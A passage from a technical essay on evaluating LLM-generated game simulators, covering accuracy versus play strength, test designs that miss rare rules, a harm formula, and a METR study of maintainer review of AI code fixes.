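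| Game | Transition accuracy | Inference accuracy | Against the true program | Against Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100% | – | All draws | Won 2.5%, lost 0% |
| Connect Four | 100% | – | Won 48.5%, lost 51.5% | Won 100% |
| Generalized tic-tac-toe | 100% | – | Won 62.5%, lost 37.5% | Won 91%, lost 8.5% |
| Generalized chess | 100% | – | Won 33.5%, lost 30% | Won 100% |
| Backgammon | 99.9% | – | Won 7.5%, lost 92.5% | Won 100% |
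| Quadranto | 100% | 98.6% | Won 8.5%, lost 5% | Won 83%, lost 13% |
| Hand of War | 98.1% | 93.6% | Won 25.5%, lost 66.5% | Won 34%, lost 59% |
| Bargaining | 98.3% | 100% | Earned 7.8 to the opponent's 5.4 | Earned 8.9 to Gemini's 4.0 |
| Leduc poker | 99.8% | 100% | Lost 0.2 chips per game | Won 0.8 chips per game |
| Gin Rummy | 74.6% | 53.8% | Lost 116 points per game | Won 122 points per game |

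The four programs with perfect transition accuracy and no hidden information did about as well as the true program. The generated side led in generalized tic-tac-toe and Bargaining, but in those games it also had a function, written by Gemini, for judging positions. The other side had none, so these leads don't mean that the generated rules were better.

Surprisingly, the generated backgammon program lost more than nine games in ten, according to a table in Lehrach and colleagues' paper. This conflicts with their statement that neither side clearly won any of the games of perfect information. The program's accuracy was 99.9% on the test steps and 100% in the matches against Gemini, but those matches were a weak test because Gemini forfeited every one. A rare mistake about an important rule could explain the losses, but so could a problem outside the rules, such as code slow enough to run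 out of time.

The Hand of War programs also played far worse than their accuracy suggests. Against a player who moved at random, they won only 33% of their games and lost about 60%. Another set of programs for the same game won about 62% against the random player, so bad luck in the cards can't explain the difference. Forfeits probably contributed, since the first set forfeited 50 of the 118 games it lost to Gemini.

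In Gin Rummy, the programs passed only 78% of the transition checks even on the recordings they were meant to match, and 75% on new games, though the paper's text gives 84% and 79%. Against the true program, they forfeited 94% of their games. They beat Gemini only because Gemini forfeited almost every game, so a win over a language model can be very weak evidence that a program's rules are correct. Resamplers that guess a state instead of a history raised inference accuracy to 95%, but the programs still forfeited nearly every game against the true program, because a good guess about the cards doesn't help if the program then allows an illegal move.

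### Low accuracy with adequate play

A resampler can also do badly on tests without ruining play. In Bargaining, two players divide a set of items, and neither knows how much the other values them. When the recordings left out the hidden information (the closed-deck setting), inference accuracy on new games fell from 100% to 67%.

| Bargaining | Recordings with hidden information | Recordings without it |
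|---|---|---|
| Inference accuracy on new games | 100% | 67% |
| Payoff against Gemini | 8.9 to 4.0 | 7.1 to 6.5 |
| Payoff against the true program | 7.8 to 5.4 | 6.9 to 6.0 |

Lehrach and colleagues conclude that play did not get significantly worse. That conclusion is generous, because the program's payoff against Gemini fell by a fifth and most of its lead disappeared. But the program still earned more than either opponent, even though its resampler failed a third of its tests. This is probably because a wrong guess about the other player does harm only if it changes which offer looks best. In Hand of War, the programs written without hidden information played better, and they are the set that beat the random player. Lehrach and colleagues suspect that being free to use simpler states helped. Play in Gin Rummy got even worse, and the programs forfeited at least 97% of their games against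 the random player.

In a similar example, *Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had language models write simulators of Atari games, then measured how well the simulators predicted the game and how far a planner got with them. In Montezuma's Revenge, a maze game, the simulator predicted the player's exact position after the chosen action only 48.7% of the time, yet the planner reached five of eight goals in the real game. The planner was itself a language model and could restart from a checkpoint when it got stuck, so some of that progress may not have come from the simulator. The paper treats the link between prediction and progress only as a correlation.

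### A missing rule that passes the test

Aguilar Martín looked for the opposite case, a program that passes an accuracy test and then loses. He started with the small chess variant that stops after 100 moves and added a rule. If both generals (the pieces a player must capture to win) are still on the board at the limit, the player with more pieces wins. Without the rule, such a game is a draw.

The rule decided only 76 of 3,000 random games (2.5%). Aguilar Martín says it decides about half of games between competent players, by which he means search programs. That looks too high, since only 28% to 43% of such games reached the limit in his other measurements, but the rule clearly matters much more in competent play than in random play.

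His acceptance test required a program to match every step of about 40 random playthroughs. A program without the extra rule, which matters only at the move limit when the players have unequal pieces, passes if the rule decides none of those playthroughs. It also agrees with the true game in at least 98% of the positions that a search visits, because few of them meet those conditions. A high average accuracy can therefore hide the missing rule, even when accuracy is measured on the positions that a search visits.

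To measure the effect of the missing rule, he played 2,400 games between a search that used the true rules and one that used a hand-written program without the extra rule. The second search won 40.4% of its games, counting each draw as half a win. It won 49.5% in another 2,400 games in which both sides used the true rules. The missing rule therefore lowered its win rate by 9.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.5 to 11.7. Without the rule, the search scores reaching the limit as a draw, so it doesn't avoid getting there a piece down.

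He then repeated the experiment with programs that a smaller version of GPT-5.4 wrote from the rules.

| Rules in the prompt | Programs that passed | Win rate of those programs | Cost in play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra rule | 9 of 20 | 34.5% | 15.4 points |
| Complete | 20 of 20 | 47.1% | 2.4 points |

All nine programs that passed without the extra rule lost more often than they should have. Such programs passed only when the rule had decided none of the random games in the test. Their shortfall was larger than the hand-written program's, probably because they had other faults too. Programs written from the complete rules also seem to have had faults, although their shortfall of 2.4 points is barely distinguishable from zero.

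This is good evidence that a program can pass and still play badly, but not that it happens often. Aguilar Martín chose the rule because it was rare in random play but important in competent play, and such rules were hard to find. Of the five he tried in Connect Four, three strongly affected play, but each of those decided at least 12% of random games, so 40 random games would miss any one of them less than 1% of the time.

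He also found no such problem when the prompt contained the complete rules of a small game. He generated 30 programs for generalized tic-tac-toe, the original chess variant and the board game Trike. Seven failed the test. The other 23 passed, and their accuracy dropped by at most 0.8 points in the positions that their own search visited.

### How much harm to expect

Aguilar Martín combines the cost of a missing rule with the chance that the acceptance test overlooks it:

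harm = κ × (1 − r)^N.

Here κ is the cost in play. The second factor is the escape probability from the stress tests, where r is now the share of random games that reveal the missing rule. With his figures and 40 games, the result is

9.1 × (1 − 0.0253)^40 = 9.1 × 0.358 = 3.3 points.

(His own table has 4.3 because it uses a rounded loss of 12 points.) The 3.3 points are an average over all programs that lack the rule, including the 64% that the test rejects and nobody uses. Anyone who uses one of the 36% that pass loses the full 9.1 points. With 100 random games, the average loss would fall to 0.7 points.

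Changing the move limit changes how often the rule comes up in random play. The next table uses his measured frequencies and a loss of 9.1 points throughout.

| Move limit | Random games that the rule decides | Chance that 40 random games miss it | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10.7% | 1% | 0.1 points |
| 80 | 5.6% | 10% | 0.9 points |
| 100 | 2.5% | 36% | 3.3 points |
| 120 | 1.1% | 63% | 5.8 points |
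| 140 | 0.7% | 77% | 7.0 points |

The constant cost is an assumption, but Aguilar Martín's results give it some support. When he raised the limit from 30 moves to 100, the share of random games that reached it fell from 44% to 7%, while the share of competent games that reached it stayed between 18% and 28%.

The formula is too optimistic for the four-tier suite because it applies to a test that compares each random game with the true one. The suite's random playthroughs only check general properties, and a program that declares a draw at the move limit breaks none of them. Only a scenario that played to the limit could therefore reveal the missing rule, however many random playthroughs were added.

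### Beacon: a perfect score and no wins

The same thing can happen with hidden information, and Aguilar Martín's invented game Beacon is the most extreme case.

Each player has a secret type, 0 or 1. The players take turns until each has made eight safe moves. A player's safe move is

(k + t) mod 2,

where k is the number of safe moves she has made so far and t is her type. Type 0 has to play 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and type 1 has to play 1, 0, 1, 0. Any other move loses immediately. If both players survive, each guesses the other's type, and a player who is the only one to guess right wins. A single safe move gives a player's type away, so two competent players always guess correctly and draw.

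A random player has a 50% chance of surviving each move. Both players survive all 16 moves in one random game out of 65,536, so a test of 2,000 random games has a 97% chance of never reaching the guesses.

Aguilar Martín wrote an inference function (his counterpart to the resampler) that is correct until the final round, when it reports the opposite of the opponent's type. It passed all 8,156 checks in 2,000 random playthroughs, but lost all 1,200 games against the correct function.

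He then replaced one of the 2,000 random playthroughs with a game between competent players, which he produced by running a search on the true program. The test then found four mistakes in 8,190 checks and rejected the function. A systematic search of the game that explored the deepest positions first also exposed the error, after 17 positions. It was this quick because every unsafe move ends the game, which leaves a single line of play to follow. In most games, the number of lines grows far too fast for such a search.

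Beacon proves that a perfect test score can accompany a 0% win rate, but it is an artificial game with an error its inventor added deliberately, so it doesn't show that language models make such errors. Poker seems less vulnerable, because its longest betting sequences come from repeated raises, which random players make more often than competent ones. In Leduc poker, every situation that competent players reached also came up in random play, except when Aguilar Martín allowed far more raises than usual.

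### Adding competent play to the test

One competent game was enough to reveal the error in Beacon because every competent game reaches the final round. Other errors take more games to find. If the extra chess rule decided a quarter of competent games, ten competent games would have a 94% chance of revealing that it was missing, and about 112 random games would be needed for the same chance.

The upper bound from the stress tests, ln(1/δ)/N, also extends to mixed tests like these. If a share λ of the N test games comes from a competent player and the program passes, then with confidence 1 − δ, the share of that player's games that run into an error is at most

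ln(1/δ) / (λN).

With 100 test games, half of them played competently, the bound at 95% confidence is 3/50, or 6%. The tester has to draw the games after the program is finished, and the bound covers only the kind of player in the test. A stronger player might reach positions that the test games didn't.

The pass mark also matters. Aguilar Martín used competent games to test a chess program that lacked the extra rule, and its accuracy fell only to 99.96%. It would have passed if the pass mark had been 99.9%.

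The models also didn't fix the error after it was found. He gave them 54 real examples of the rule at work and up to 12 rounds of correction, and they still didn't add the rule. In another test, the error messages showed the correct rewards next to the wrong ones, and all 12 programs still lacked the rule. When the prompt stated the rule, the model implemented it on the first attempt. So if a program fails on competently played games, the tester should first check whether the written rules are complete. Most of these results come from GPT-5.4 models, and newer ones may be better at working out a rule from examples.

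Getting a competent player is the hard part for a new game. Aguilar Martín's player ran on the true program, and so did the search players in Lehrach and colleagues' test set. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* could include search play in its comparison because human-written versions of the games already existed.

Without a true program, a tester could run the search on the generated program and apply the general checks to the positions it reaches. That would catch a crash at the move limit, but not a missing rule. To find one, the tester could compare the program's behavior in those positions with that of a program written independently by a second model. But if the written rules were incomplete, both programs would probably lack the same rule, and someone who knows the game would have to notice. Serapio and colleagues suggest matches against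 people as one way to evaluate the programs, which might reveal such gaps.

### What software maintainers accept

Ordinary software can also pass its tests without being good enough to use. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI agents fix real problems in open-source Python projects and automated tests grade the fixes. Four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 fixes by AI agents, of which 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each fix.

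Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. After adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. The share of problems solved was 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than when judged by the tests.

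Some rejections were about style, which hardly matters for a game program that only a search will use. But the maintainers also rejected fixes that broke other code or didn't solve the problem, which would matter in any program. People had also screened the benchmark's tests for mistakes, so those tests had received more scrutiny than the game scenarios.

The agents had only one attempt and couldn't respond to the reviews, whereas a human programmer normally would. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be smaller now. The maintainers also looked at failed fixes for 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid fix.
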